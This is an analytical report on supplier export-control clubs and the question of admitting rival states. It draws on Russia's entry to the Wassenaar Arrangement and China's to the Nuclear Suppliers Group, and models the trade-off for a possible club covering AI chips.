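# Admitting rival powers to supplier clubs: Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement, China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the case of AI compute

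## What supplier clubs do and how they decide

A supplier club is an informal group of exporting states that agree to control the same sensitive goods, such as reactor parts, missile engines, the chemical ingredients of nerve agents, and certain lasers and electronics. Diplomats call this a multilateral export control regime. The four main clubs all decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting.

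That rule makes it hard to decide whether to admit a rival, meaning a state whose security interests conflict with those of most members. Admitting the rival brings its exports under the common rules, but it also lets the rival block new controls and new members. When is admission worthwhile, and would it be for China in a club of states that supply the chips and data centres behind AI? Most of the evidence comes from Russia and China, which each already belong to at least one club.

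### Licences and control lists

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer abroad. The exporter applies before shipping. According to the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the club for conventional arms, officials may consider the destination country, the security of its region, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the stated use. Most applications probably succeed. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, suggests thinking of the system as a "trade enabler" because a government can allow most of a risky trade if it can still stop the few shipments that worry it. Customs officers check goods against their licences at the border, and companies that ship without a licence face fines or other penalties.

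Export controls traditionally apply to every destination, unlike sanctions, which target one state or buyer to change its behaviour. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) stresses that the clubs' controls are neutral between countries in this sense. This neutrality is part of why states that distrust each other can belong to the same club.

Governments don't want to license every export, so each publishes a control list of the goods, software and technology that need a licence. Usually one list covers military equipment and another covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Wassenaar's military list has 22 categories. Its dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers.

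The entries describe technical properties and rarely name products. For example, the European Union's dual-use list covers cameras built around a particular type of heat-sensing detector that responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. As Evans points out, it has no entry for "infrared cameras". Precise entries make it easier for companies to work out whether their products are controlled, but officials have to revise the wording whenever the technology changes. Broad entries need fewer revisions but lead to many more licence applications for harmless goods.

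Governments can also control goods that are not on any list. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime agreed in 2003, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, to require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for the weapons their club tries to restrain. Officials call this a catch-all control. It helps only when someone has reason to suspect the buyer, so it is a poor substitute for a list.

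### The four clubs

| Club | Founded | What it covers | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; related dual-use items | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items usable for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction; related items | 35 | Yes | No |
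| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; related dual-use items | 42 | Yes | No |

The founding years come from SIPRI's June 2026 overview. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates its first seven participants, including Russia, to 1974 and China's entry to 2004. The member counts come from the clubs' own documents: the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a self-description that the group circulates through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); the Australia Group chair's statement (2026); the MTCR's published membership list; and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). SIPRI reports that China's applications to the three clubs it is not in stalled.

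Each club also has guidelines on how to treat the items on its list, and some are much stricter than others. As a rule, NSG members supply specifically nuclear items to a state that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its nuclear material. MTCR members start from a strong presumption of refusal for any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they rule out exporting the factories that make them. Wassenaar gives its members more discretion. They agree to require licences for everything on the lists and to report certain sales and refusals to one another, but under the founding text, the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), each state alone decides whether to transfer or deny any item.

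### From a proposal to a licence

Most changes to control lists happen in Wassenaar, which considers about 60 proposals in an average year by Evans's count. The other clubs handle a few each year, or go for long periods with none. In 2007, for example, Wassenaar members considered a proposal to change the entry on fibre lasers. The technical argument was that these lasers had become so light, small and efficient that a soldier could carry one as a battery-powered dazzle weapon, hazardous to the naked eye at hundreds of metres or more.

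The state that sponsors such a change fills in a form with thirteen sections. It gives the current and proposed wording and explains why the item matters militarily. It must also say whether states outside the club sell the same item, whether governments can realistically control it, and whether another club already controls it. Ideas for additions often come from defence ministries, while requests for deletions tend to come from companies that are losing sales.

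The sponsor normally uploads the form to a secure system in early March, and other governments have until June to work out a position. In June national experts meet for two weeks, divide the harder proposals among technical working groups, and finish by polling each state on each proposal. Over the summer the delegations bargain, often in pairs, over the numbers in the text, such as wattage and wavelength. If no state objects when the experts meet again in the autumn, the text goes to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually in December. If a state does object, the experts either drop the proposal or carry it into the next year. By an unspoken rule, the sponsor has to withdraw a proposal after three years and start again with a new draft, so a state can force a withdrawal by objecting until then.

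After the plenary adds an entry to the club's list, each member must still put it into its own law. Some states do this at once because their law refers to the Wassenaar list, while others need most of a year to translate the text or fit it into a different structure. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list in September 2026 to match decisions that three of the clubs had taken in 2025. Wassenaar's plenary had met nine months earlier, in December 2025.

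The new wording affects a company selling a laser only after that. A licensing officer compares the product with the entry, which can take some interpretation, and if they match, decides whether to allow the sale to that customer.

Getting a change from proposal to national law takes at least a year. For a new technology it can take up to three, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In the 1990s it took around two years, according to Evans's history of computer controls, and in that time the performance of a computer was likely to double. Members had to guess where to set the threshold, because one left unchanged would soon cover ordinary commercial machines. New computer designs had also fallen outside the wording of earlier controls more than once. A list that nobody can amend burdens trade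 in goods that have become commonplace and misses those that have just begun to matter.

The NSG also updates its control lists, but through a less regular process. Its policy body, the Consultative Group, refers technical questions to a group of experts when it sees a need. The plenary adopts any amendments, and the chair sends them to the IAEA for publication. In the largest recent overhaul, from 2010 to 2013, members made about 120 proposals and approved 54.

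### Political commitments and national decisions

None of the four clubs rests on a treaty. Brockmann, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, describes their lists and guidelines as politically rather than legally binding, so a member that breaks them faces no court or fine. The MTCR has no arrangements for verifying compliance; when one member doubts another's conduct, the two governments discuss it. The lists get their legal force from national law. Evans found that members copy them almost word for word, on the understanding that a state may add items but may not leave any out. The value of a new member's promise therefore depends heavily on its licensing office and customs service, over which the club has no authority.

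Each member government decides for itself whether to license a sale. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licence applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply, and the MTCR and the Australia Group also leave licensing to their members. Members do share information about refusals. When one Wassenaar member reports that it has denied a licence, the others may still approve a similar sale. In the MTCR and the NSG, a member considering a sale that another has refused must consult that state first, but does not need its agreement. Germany and Russia, for example, cannot block each other's exports by objecting within a club.

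A member can also adopt stricter controls than the club's without its permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the United States adopted on its own authority, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. But such a rule binds only those whom US law can reach, and supplier clubs exist because a buyer refused by one supplier will try the next.

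### Where a member has a veto

Members of a supplier club make nearly all their collective decisions by consensus, including what goes on its lists, what its guidelines say, who holds the chair and who may join. In the NSG and the MTCR, public statements also need consensus, and neither club could agree on one at its 2022 plenary, after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. Wassenaar avoided this problem because its chair issues the annual statement without needing every member's agreement. The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, strongly condemned the invasion. Russia also held the MTCR's rotating chair when the war began. Brockmann reports that most members stopped working with the chair, and that Russian officials kept making visits in the club's name until Switzerland took over in October.

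A lost statement does little damage to export controls. Three other uses of the veto matter more, and they have different effects.

**Changes to the list.** Any member can keep a new item off the list, even for reasons unrelated to the item. Evans noted in 2014 that several states had at some point vetoed every change in a given year to make a political point. Since 2022, Russia has blocked additions in the clubs it belongs to, but Wassenaar's members still agreed in December 2025 to update entries on lasers and imaging sensors and to delete some temperature sensors that no longer have military significance. Deleting an entry also takes consensus, so a rival that joins a club cannot remove existing controls without the other members' agreement.

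**New members.** The clubs publish the factors they weigh when a state applies. For the NSG these include the ability to supply listed items, a working system of export control law, and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. The MTCR sends teams from four member states to the applicant's capital. An applicant that satisfies every factor still has no right to enter. The NSG requires consensus for each invitation, a rule that NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* traces to a procedure adopted in 1993. India has joined the other three clubs, but China has blocked its application to the NSG. No club has grown since the Australia Group admitted India in 2018. A state outside a club can still become an adherent by declaring that it will apply the club's lists and guidelines, but it has no vote on what goes into them.

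**Removing a member.** Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion. CSIS concludes that expelling a state would need the agreement of all 42 members, including the state itself. The MTCR also requires every current member's consent for any decision on membership, so it cannot expel a member against its will either. The other members can stop cooperating with a state they no longer trust, as most of the MTCR did with its Russian chair, or leave and form a new group, but they cannot take away its vote. A government deciding whether to admit a rival therefore has to judge how that state will behave for as long as the club lasts.

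## How Russia and China were admitted, and what changed

The United States has twice had to decide whether to support a rival's entry to a supplier club, first with Russia in 1995 and then with China in 2004. Both times, American officials used the candidate's wish to join to ask for changes in what it exported, and they obtained promises. Both countries have remained members, although Russia withdrew from its main promise after five years and China went on to build reactors in Pakistan that the United States considers a breach of the rules.

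### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a club whose purpose was to keep technology from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. CoCom began in 1949 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Their officials met in Paris to agree which goods to withhold. The US Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) says that any member could stop another from exporting a controlled item. No club today gives its members so broad a veto. The United States was the most likely to block exports, while France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more interested in making sales easier.

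After the Soviet Union broke up, CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to replace it with a broader arrangement. They also decided that from January 1994 each government would make the final decision on its own exports, so they gave up their veto over one another's sales before settling whether to admit Russia. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, before a successor was ready, and in the meantime each state kept applying the old lists under its own law.

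Russia said at a summit in Moscow that same January that it wanted to join. The obstacle was Iran, with which Russia had signed a large arms contract in 1991 and a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1992. According to The Moscow Times' *Arms Sales Criticized*, Lynn Davis, the US under secretary of state handling the talks, said that everybody wanted Russia in the new club but that it must first stop selling arms to Iran. By early 1995 the former CoCom members were deadlocked. The United States would not accept Russia while the sales continued, and the other members would not start without Russia because they saw little sense in an arms export club that left out one of the largest arms exporters.

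### The understanding on Iran

Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, broke the deadlock in June 1995 with a confidential document called an aide-memoire. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal* gives the main terms. Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish delivering existing orders by the end of 1999. In exchange, the United States would support Russia's participation in founding the new club.

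The drafters tried to close the obvious loopholes. Senator Joseph Biden went through leaked passages of the text at a hearing five years later, recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001). Russia had to list every outstanding order in an annex so that it could not pass off a new sale as an old one. The list reportedly included tanks, armoured vehicles, torpedoes, aerial bombs and the last of three submarines that Iran had ordered in 1988. Russia also agreed not to renegotiate old contracts to add more or different weapons. The United States said it was prepared to take "appropriate steps" to avoid penalising Russia under American law for the deliveries in the annex. In parallel exchanges, Russia agreed not to supply Iran with uranium enrichment technology or with reactors suited to making plutonium.

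Membership alone offered Russia little in return for these concessions. John Barker, a State Department official, told the senators that the United States had little direct leverage. He said it was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in sales to join a group "that would only further constrain those arms sales". Russia probably had other reasons to agree. It wanted to avoid American sanctions, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that the two countries' presidents had promised in April 1993 to work on removing obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology.

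The other governments welcomed Russia to the talks in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the governments agreed on 19 December 1995 to found the club. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without consensus, and 33 founding members, including Russia, approved the basic document that July.

In *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, a speech given in January, before the first plenary, Davis (1996) said that every participant now had a national policy against supplying arms to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and that the United States would demand the same of later applicants. She acknowledged that no other state had supported the United States in seeking a rule that members notify one another before a sale, and that some participants objected to singling out particular regions or countries. The club's founding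 document therefore says that the club is not directed against any state. Russia made its promise on Iran in a separate bilateral document that the other members had not signed.

Russia kept the central part of that promise for about five years. As far as the State Department knew, it signed no new contracts with Iran for advanced conventional weapons. It followed the other terms less closely. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia agreed to about $200 million of arms sales to Iran between 1996 and 1999, and early in 2000 Iran began to receive five transport helicopters that were reportedly not in the annex. Russia also missed the 1999 deadline, asked for an extension, and continued its deliveries after the United States objected. Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst and former adviser to the Republican senator John McCain, judged these violations minor and of little military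 significance.

The understanding collapsed after *The New York Times* quoted sections of the aide-memoire in October 2000, weeks before a presidential election in which Gore was a candidate. Republican senators accused him of having secretly agreed to ignore American law. Early in November the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told Washington that Russia would withdraw from the understanding on 1 December, citing the publicity. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) reports that a senior American official called this a pretext and said Russia wanted to be free to sell arms to Iran. The United States threatened sanctions if Russia signed new contracts, but it had no way to threaten Russia's seat in Wassenaar.

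Barker argued that without the bargain Russia could have sold Iran surface-to-air missiles, which Iran still wanted. Biden told the same hearing that Russian arms deals with Iran under President Clinton were a tenth of what they had been under his predecessor. That comparison probably overstates the agreement's effect, since the earlier period includes the big contract of 1991, and Iran may not have needed another large order for some years. Still, Russian officials and newspapers complained that American pressure had cost the country billions of dollars, which suggests that Russia did forgo some sales while the bargain lasted.

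It is harder to say how much of this restraint came from membership. Russia made its promise to get in, but kept most of it for several years after joining, when the United States could no longer offer or withhold admission. By then, American officials had to use other pressure. In January 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to Ivanov that Russia's sales to Iran could still bring sanctions. Russia was also using its vote to oppose stricter rules. At the December 1999 plenary, American officials proposed more detailed reporting of exports and a ban on sales that another member had refused. Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked both, although France and Germany had also resisted American proposals for advance notice of arms sales.

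### China's route to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China had also been a target of CoCom, and the United States and its allies did not invite it to join Wassenaar, citing its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan among other shortcomings. Its record as a nuclear supplier was also poor. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that China had been exporting nuclear materials without international inspection since 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency. China also assisted Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* (2005), investigators had found that China gave Pakistan the design of a 25-kiloton warhead in the mid-1980s.

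China's reforms began as part of a bargain over trade with the United States. The two countries had reached a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but exports under it could not begin until the president certified to Congress that China met certain nonproliferation conditions. In 1995 American negotiators set out what China would have to do. They asked it, among other things, to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, a smaller group that interprets what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of nuclear exporters.

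China joined the Zangger Committee rather than the NSG because it could do so while still supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma, an American official later told Congress in the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). International inspectors would have access to that reactor, but Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards, which the NSG required and the Zangger Committee did not.

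China then adopted the NSG's lists anyway. In September 1997 it issued nuclear export controls with a list the same in substance as the NSG's, and in 1998 it did the same for dual-use nuclear goods. An American negotiator had suggested that China use the NSG's dual-use list, which already existed in Chinese. Chinese officials replied that they couldn't slavishly copy what others had done, but when their list came out the following spring, the entries matched the NSG's down to the indentations. In January 1998 President Clinton told Congress that China had made "substantial strides" and now had a nationwide system of nuclear export controls.

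By 2002 Chinese diplomats were asking how the NSG treats contracts a state signed before joining. The NSG's guidelines exempt such contracts, a practice officials call grandfathering. At their 2003 plenary, NSG members agreed to pursue China's membership, and that autumn the Chinese asked about grandfathering again. China applied on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the guidelines and to make full-scope safeguards a legal condition of its nuclear exports, by government decree if new legislation took too long.

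China's application soon became linked to those of Estonia, Lithuania and Malta. Russia was reluctant to accept the two Baltic states, and in response 21 EU members told the chair that they wanted to discuss all four candidates at the plenary. By mid-May only nine governments, including the United States and Russia, had sent an unqualified yes on China.

### The argument in Washington

The House committee held its hearing on 18 May 2004, ten days before the NSG decided. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, argued for admitting China. He said China had cooperated in the Zangger Committee for seven years, its nuclear industry was growing, and as a member it would have to follow the same rules as other suppliers. He also argued that Chinese officials would hear regularly from more than 40 other governments, whereas the pressure until then had come largely from Washington.

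Several members of Congress wanted more concessions from China before the United States supported its admission. The United States had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies the month before, mostly over missile and chemical exports, and Representative Gary Ackerman thought it should also make China press Pakistan to improve its export controls. Wolf answered that a seat in the NSG did not give the United States that much leverage. The United States had been encouraging China to join for nine years, and he argued that adding conditions at the last moment would gain nothing on missiles and would end the cooperation on nuclear exports.

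Representative Nick Smith noted that Russia belonged to the NSG and still had what he called a terrible proliferation record, and he asked why membership would improve China's. Wolf thought Russia had been difficult in the NSG because it was protecting its nuclear trade with India. He did not expect the same trouble from China because, he said, such supply relationships were "not an issue for China". This was an odd claim, since China had agreed two weeks earlier to build a second reactor for Pakistan.

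Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the committee, made the better forecast when he warned that China might justify further sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts" to the one it had just signed. He wanted an exact written account of that contract before China joined. Ackerman then asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he wasn't aware that the United States had asked for it. The United States had asked China to provide information promptly, but Wolf knew of no reply.

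Gore had obtained much more from Russia in 1995, when he secured an annex of outstanding orders before agreeing to support its entry. With China, the United States mostly stated expectations. It expected China to support a ban on new transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and a rule requiring buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. Wolf did not describe China's support for either measure as a condition of membership.

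The NSG accepted China on 28 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*. Estonia, Lithuania and Malta joined at the same meeting, according to the association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*.

### Reactors at Chashma

The first Chashma reactor, with a capacity of 325 megawatts, began operating in 2000, according to The Hindu. China agreed to supply the second on 4 May 2004, just over three weeks before it joined the NSG. The guidelines would have barred China from making that sale as a member, but the agreement was exempt because it came first. Exempting earlier agreements gives every candidate a reason to sign its most doubtful contracts before it joins. China's repeated questions about grandfathering suggest that its officials had noticed this incentive.

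*Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports that, according to people who were present when China joined, China told the other members it would sell Pakistan no power reactors beyond the first two and listed what it still had to deliver under its old agreement. Hibbs was then at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. If this account is right, Lantos's written inventory existed in some form but was not public.

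In April 2005 Pakistani officials were already telling reporters that China wanted to build more reactors. Hibbs found what looked like confirmation in March 2010 at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing, where a Chinese state company's display panel listed two new Chashma units among its coming projects. The Hindu puts their capacity at 340 megawatts each and the agreement's value at $2.375 billion.

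China could have asked the NSG for an exemption, as the United States had successfully done for India in 2008, but it argued that it did not need one because the new units continued an arrangement older than its membership. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traces this arrangement to a civil nuclear accord from 1985, while NTI refers to an agreement from 2003. Indian and American critics replied that China had not included units 3 and 4 in its 2004 declaration to the NSG. The 1985 accord is also too broad a basis for a grandfathering exemption. If a general cooperation accord covers every reactor that the two governments later decide to build, the exemption never expires and the safeguards rule never applies to Chinese sales to Pakistan.

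The other members had no common response. At the 2010 plenary several of them, including the United States, asked China to explain, and its officials gave only vague assurances that all exports would follow the guidelines. In March 2011 Robert Blake of the State Department said in Beijing that building units 3 and 4 would be inconsistent with the commitments China made when it joined. Members seem to have let the matter drop at the next plenary, that June. Domain-b's *NSG clears Sino-Pak n-deal* (2011) reports that Indian officials thought a short Chinese statement about grandfathering had been enough for the other members. An unnamed diplomat quoted in Dawn thought that units 3 and 4 might be worth accepting if China declared them the last.

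The Congressional Research Service now counts five Chinese reactor projects at Chashma, and the United States regards only the first two as consistent with China's commitments.

China's veto was only one reason for this outcome. When members of Congress asked whether the NSG could disapprove the sale, Sharon Squassoni, an analyst at CSIS, said that it essentially could not, because it is a voluntary gathering of suppliers, the Deccan Herald reported. Under the consensus rule, the group could not formally find China in breach unless China agreed, but even with majority voting it would have had no penalty to impose. The objectors were also in a weak position because they had made an exception in 2008 for India, which likewise lacked full-scope safeguards, and had to explain why Pakistan should not have one.

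### Fuel for Tarapur

Russia had already shown that a majority of the NSG could not stop a member's export. India's Tarapur power station had been under international inspection since 1994, but other Indian nuclear sites had not, according to the Arms Control Association, so NSG members were not supposed to supply it. When Russia planned to send low-enriched uranium for the reactors, the "overwhelming majority" of the group's 39 members expressed strong concern at a meeting in December 2000. Russia sent the fuel anyway. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, a State Department statement of 16 February, Reeker (2001) called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments and asked Russia to cancel the arrangement.

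Like China later, Russia pointed to an exception. The guidelines allow a member to supply fuel if a reactor might become dangerous without it, as Rediff explains, and Russia said Tarapur needed the uranium to operate safely. Russia used the same clause in 2006, when it agreed to supply the station again. In an exchange published by the Indian Embassy in Washington, a reporter asked an Indian official whether Russia could do this unilaterally or needed the NSG's clearance. The official replied that Russia had notified the group and identified the clause.

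Russia also made a grandfathering claim. The Soviet Union had reached an understanding with India in 1988 on two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam, four years before the NSG adopted its full-scope safeguards rule, and Russia argued that this understanding exempted the project. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials disagreed because Moscow and New Delhi had signed no official agreement and no money had changed hands. China made a similar argument for the later Chashma units. In both disputes, the exporting state decided for itself whether the exception covered its sale.

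Smith was therefore right to ask in 2004 what Russia's membership had achieved. In the Tarapur case, a member had recently gone ahead despite opposition from nearly the whole group, and the NSG admitted China without changing the clauses that had allowed this.

### The effects of joining and of wanting to join

China became a more careful nuclear exporter, but most of the improvement came before it joined the NSG. In the 1990s it sharply reduced its nuclear transfers and copied the NSG's lists, although it had been invited to join the NSG and had preferred the Zangger Committee. Civil nuclear trade with the United States was a more obvious incentive than NSG membership. China would probably have made those reforms even if the NSG had never invited it.

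China is in the NSG and outside the MTCR, and its missile record is worse than its nuclear one. That gap predates its NSG membership, so it doesn't show that joining made a difference. Wolf told Congress in 2004, before China joined, that it was already enforcing its nuclear controls better than its missile and chemical ones. More recently, the Congressional Research Service reports that the Chinese government has stopped taking a direct part in nuclear proliferation, whereas a State Department report from April 2026 called companies in China Iran's primary source of equipment and technology for its ballistic missiles. China's nuclear record still has problems. In March 2025 the United States put a Chinese company on a trade blacklist for contributing to nuclear work in Pakistan that is closed to inspectors.

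Wanting to join had some effect, separate from that of membership. To enter the NSG, China agreed to demand full-scope safeguards, which it had avoided doing in the 1990s, and it offered details of the second Chashma reactor that the guidelines did not yet require it to disclose. The effect on Russia was larger if the promise of a seat in Wassenaar contributed even modestly to its five years without major new arms contracts with Iran.

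The effect of membership itself is harder to identify. Other governments could question China at plenaries, and China had to defend its reactor sales in terms of the guidelines, which it would not have had to do outside the group. The safeguards rule also applied to all of China's new nuclear sales, but few countries lack full-scope safeguards, and the one that mattered most to China was Pakistan. China might have sold Pakistan more reactors, or sold them sooner, if it had stayed outside, but there is no way to check this.

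The Arms Control Association's 2005 analysis called China's approach "bargain-embedded", meaning that China complied narrowly and mainly in return for something specific. For example, after the United States sanctioned the state arms company Norinco in December 2004, Norinco offered to set up an internal system for checking its exports if Washington lifted the sanctions, and Washington refused. If this description of China's approach is accurate, a club has its best chance of changing a rival's behaviour before admission, because afterwards the rival already has what it bargained for.

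### Chinese controls without a seat

China also applied to join the MTCR in 2004. The members failed to reach consensus that October, and in September 2005 they decided not to take up the question. American and British officials both said that China had good rules on paper but was not applying them well enough, though Russia and Britain gave it more credit for progress than the United States did. The Arms Control Association counted ten other countries that failed to get in that year. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, still describes China's application as under review.

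It is less clear whether China applied to the other two clubs, the Australia Group and Wassenaar. SIPRI says that it applied to both in the 2000s, that members' worries about its exports held up the applications, and that it then lost interest. China's own accounts, such as a Foreign Ministry statement (2010) and a 2021 government white paper (China Daily, *China's Export Controls*), mention a formal application only to the MTCR and describe talks with the other two.

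None of this stopped China from adopting much of what the clubs had agreed. The Arms Control Association's analysis compared its national lists with theirs in 2005:

| Club | China's position | China's national list in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| NSG | Member since 2004 | Close to the club's lists; an update to make the dual-use list identical was overdue |
| MTCR | Applied in 2004, no consensus | Virtually identical |
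| Australia Group | Outside; six rounds of talks by 2021 | Biological list identical; chemical list covers the club's equipment and technology |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Outside; five rounds of talks, 2004–2008 | Most military items, but in broader and vaguer categories |

China's missile control list was at least as close to the missile club's list as its nuclear list was to the nuclear club's, even though China had joined the nuclear club and failed to get into the missile one. Enforcement was the weak point in all four fields. Licensing officials took a narrow view of which goods had a military use, especially when the buyer was in Iran. China relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal exports, and it published no figures on how many licences it refused. At Dandong, on the North Korean border, customs officers lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.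 Membership would not have fixed these problems, because the clubs leave enforcement to national governments.

China passed a general Export Control Law in 2020 and detailed regulations on dual-use items in 2024. SIPRI finds that these made its control lists more granular and brought them closer to those of Wassenaar and the other clubs. By then China's efforts to join Wassenaar had been stalled for well over a decade, so the hope of membership is a poor explanation for the change. China had its own reasons for wanting a working export control system, including the ability to retaliate against other countries' restrictions. Since 2023, its controls on critical minerals have gone far beyond the clubs' lists.

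This benefits Wassenaar's existing members, because Chinese exporters need licences for many of the same goods as their competitors in Wassenaar countries, but China cannot block a change to Wassenaar's lists. It is less secure than membership, however, because China can skip or rewrite a new entry without explaining itself to anyone. China is also outside the system through which members tell each other about refused licences, so its officials may license a sale to a buyer whom a member has just turned down. SIPRI suggests that the clubs review China's applications, hoping that closer involvement would draw China back towards the agreed lists, but concedes that this would be very hard in the present political climate.

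## Why a new member adds coverage and can reduce depth

Reviewing China's applications, as SIPRI suggests, makes sense only if the clubs would gain more from bringing China's exports under their rules than they would lose by giving it a vote. A simple model helps to compare this gain and loss. Coverage (c) is the share of the world's supply under the club's controls. Depth (d) is how restrictive those controls are, which depends on how many items the list contains, how strictly members treat them and how promptly they update the entries. Both run from 0 to 1. A depth of 1 means that the club controls everything its existing members would like to control, without delay.

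If a club's value is its coverage multiplied by its depth, admitting a rival is worthwhile when that product is greater with the rival inside than without it.

### Coverage times depth

Suppose a group of allies makes 80 per cent of the world's supply of some technology and controls it at a depth of 0.90. The club's value, coverage times depth, is 0.72. A rival makes another 17 per cent. If it joins, coverage rises to 0.97, but the rival blocks enough new controls to bring depth down to 0.60. The value then falls to 0.58, so the allies do better without the rival.

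These numbers are invented, and others that are just as plausible reverse the answer.

| Case | Rival outside | Rival inside | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.97 × 0.60 = 0.58 | No |
| Rival blocks less | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.78 | Yes |
| Allies make only half of world supply | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.97 × 0.60 = 0.58 | Yes |
| Rival blocks less, but controls only half of its own exports | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.885 × 0.80 = 0.71 | No, narrowly |
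| Rival blocks less, but already applies most of the list from outside | 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.83 | 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.78 | No |

The last case resembles China's position towards several of the clubs. A state that voluntarily copies a club's list already provides much of the coverage that its membership would bring.

Coverage cannot exceed 1, which limits how much depth a club should give up for it. Allies with 80 per cent of supply can increase coverage by at most a quarter, so admitting a rival leaves them worse off if it reduces their depth by more than a fifth. Allies with half of supply could lose up to half their depth before admission left them worse off. A club that already dominates its market therefore has little reason to admit a rival, even a fairly cooperative one.

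Depth is also hard to measure. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, separates what members have agreed to do from how far they cooperate in practice. The two can also differ in a supplier club, because a member can keep every entry on its national control list and still license almost any export.

A supplier club can also have broad coverage but little depth, because a member can keep every entry on its national control list and still license almost any export.

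### When one outside supplier is enough

Extra points of coverage are often not equally useful, although multiplying coverage by depth treats them as if they were. Suppose the world makes 1,000 machine tools of some type each year. The allies make 800, the rival 170 and other countries 30. A state that the club wants to restrain needs 100. If the rival is outside the club, the state can still get all 100 when the allies refuse every order, perhaps at a higher price or a lower quality, so the allies' 80 per cent coverage achieves almost nothing. If the rival joins and fully complies, the state can get only 30.

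If depth then multiplies these results, the allies alone score 0 × 0.90 = 0, and the club with the rival scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. For the same market shares, the original formula scored the allies alone higher. That formula is accurate only for a buyer that would take the world's whole output. For smaller buyers, the result depends on whether suppliers outside the club can meet the demand. Pakistan needed only one willing seller of power reactors, and it had one in China.

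This is the best argument for admitting a rival, but it assumes that the rival will refuse the sale once it joins. China, for example, kept building reactors at Chashma in Pakistan after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### The arithmetic of consensus

A new member can reduce depth because the club decides by consensus. If each of 41 members accepts a typical proposal with a probability of 0.99, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99^41, or about 66 per cent. Adding another member like the rest would hardly change this, but adding one that accepts with a probability of 0.3 would lower it to about 20 per cent. Of the 60 proposals that Wassenaar considers in an average year, about 40 would pass without that member and about 12 with it.

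Governments do not decide independently, however. Allies share intelligence and face similar commercial pressures, so they tend to object to the same proposals. If the 41 always agreed with one another, 99 per cent of proposals would pass without the rival. Sponsors also redraft proposals to meet objections, and governments trade favours. *Why don't veto players use their power?* (2009) examines vote trading as a possible reason why European Union governments usually support changes that they like less than the existing rules.

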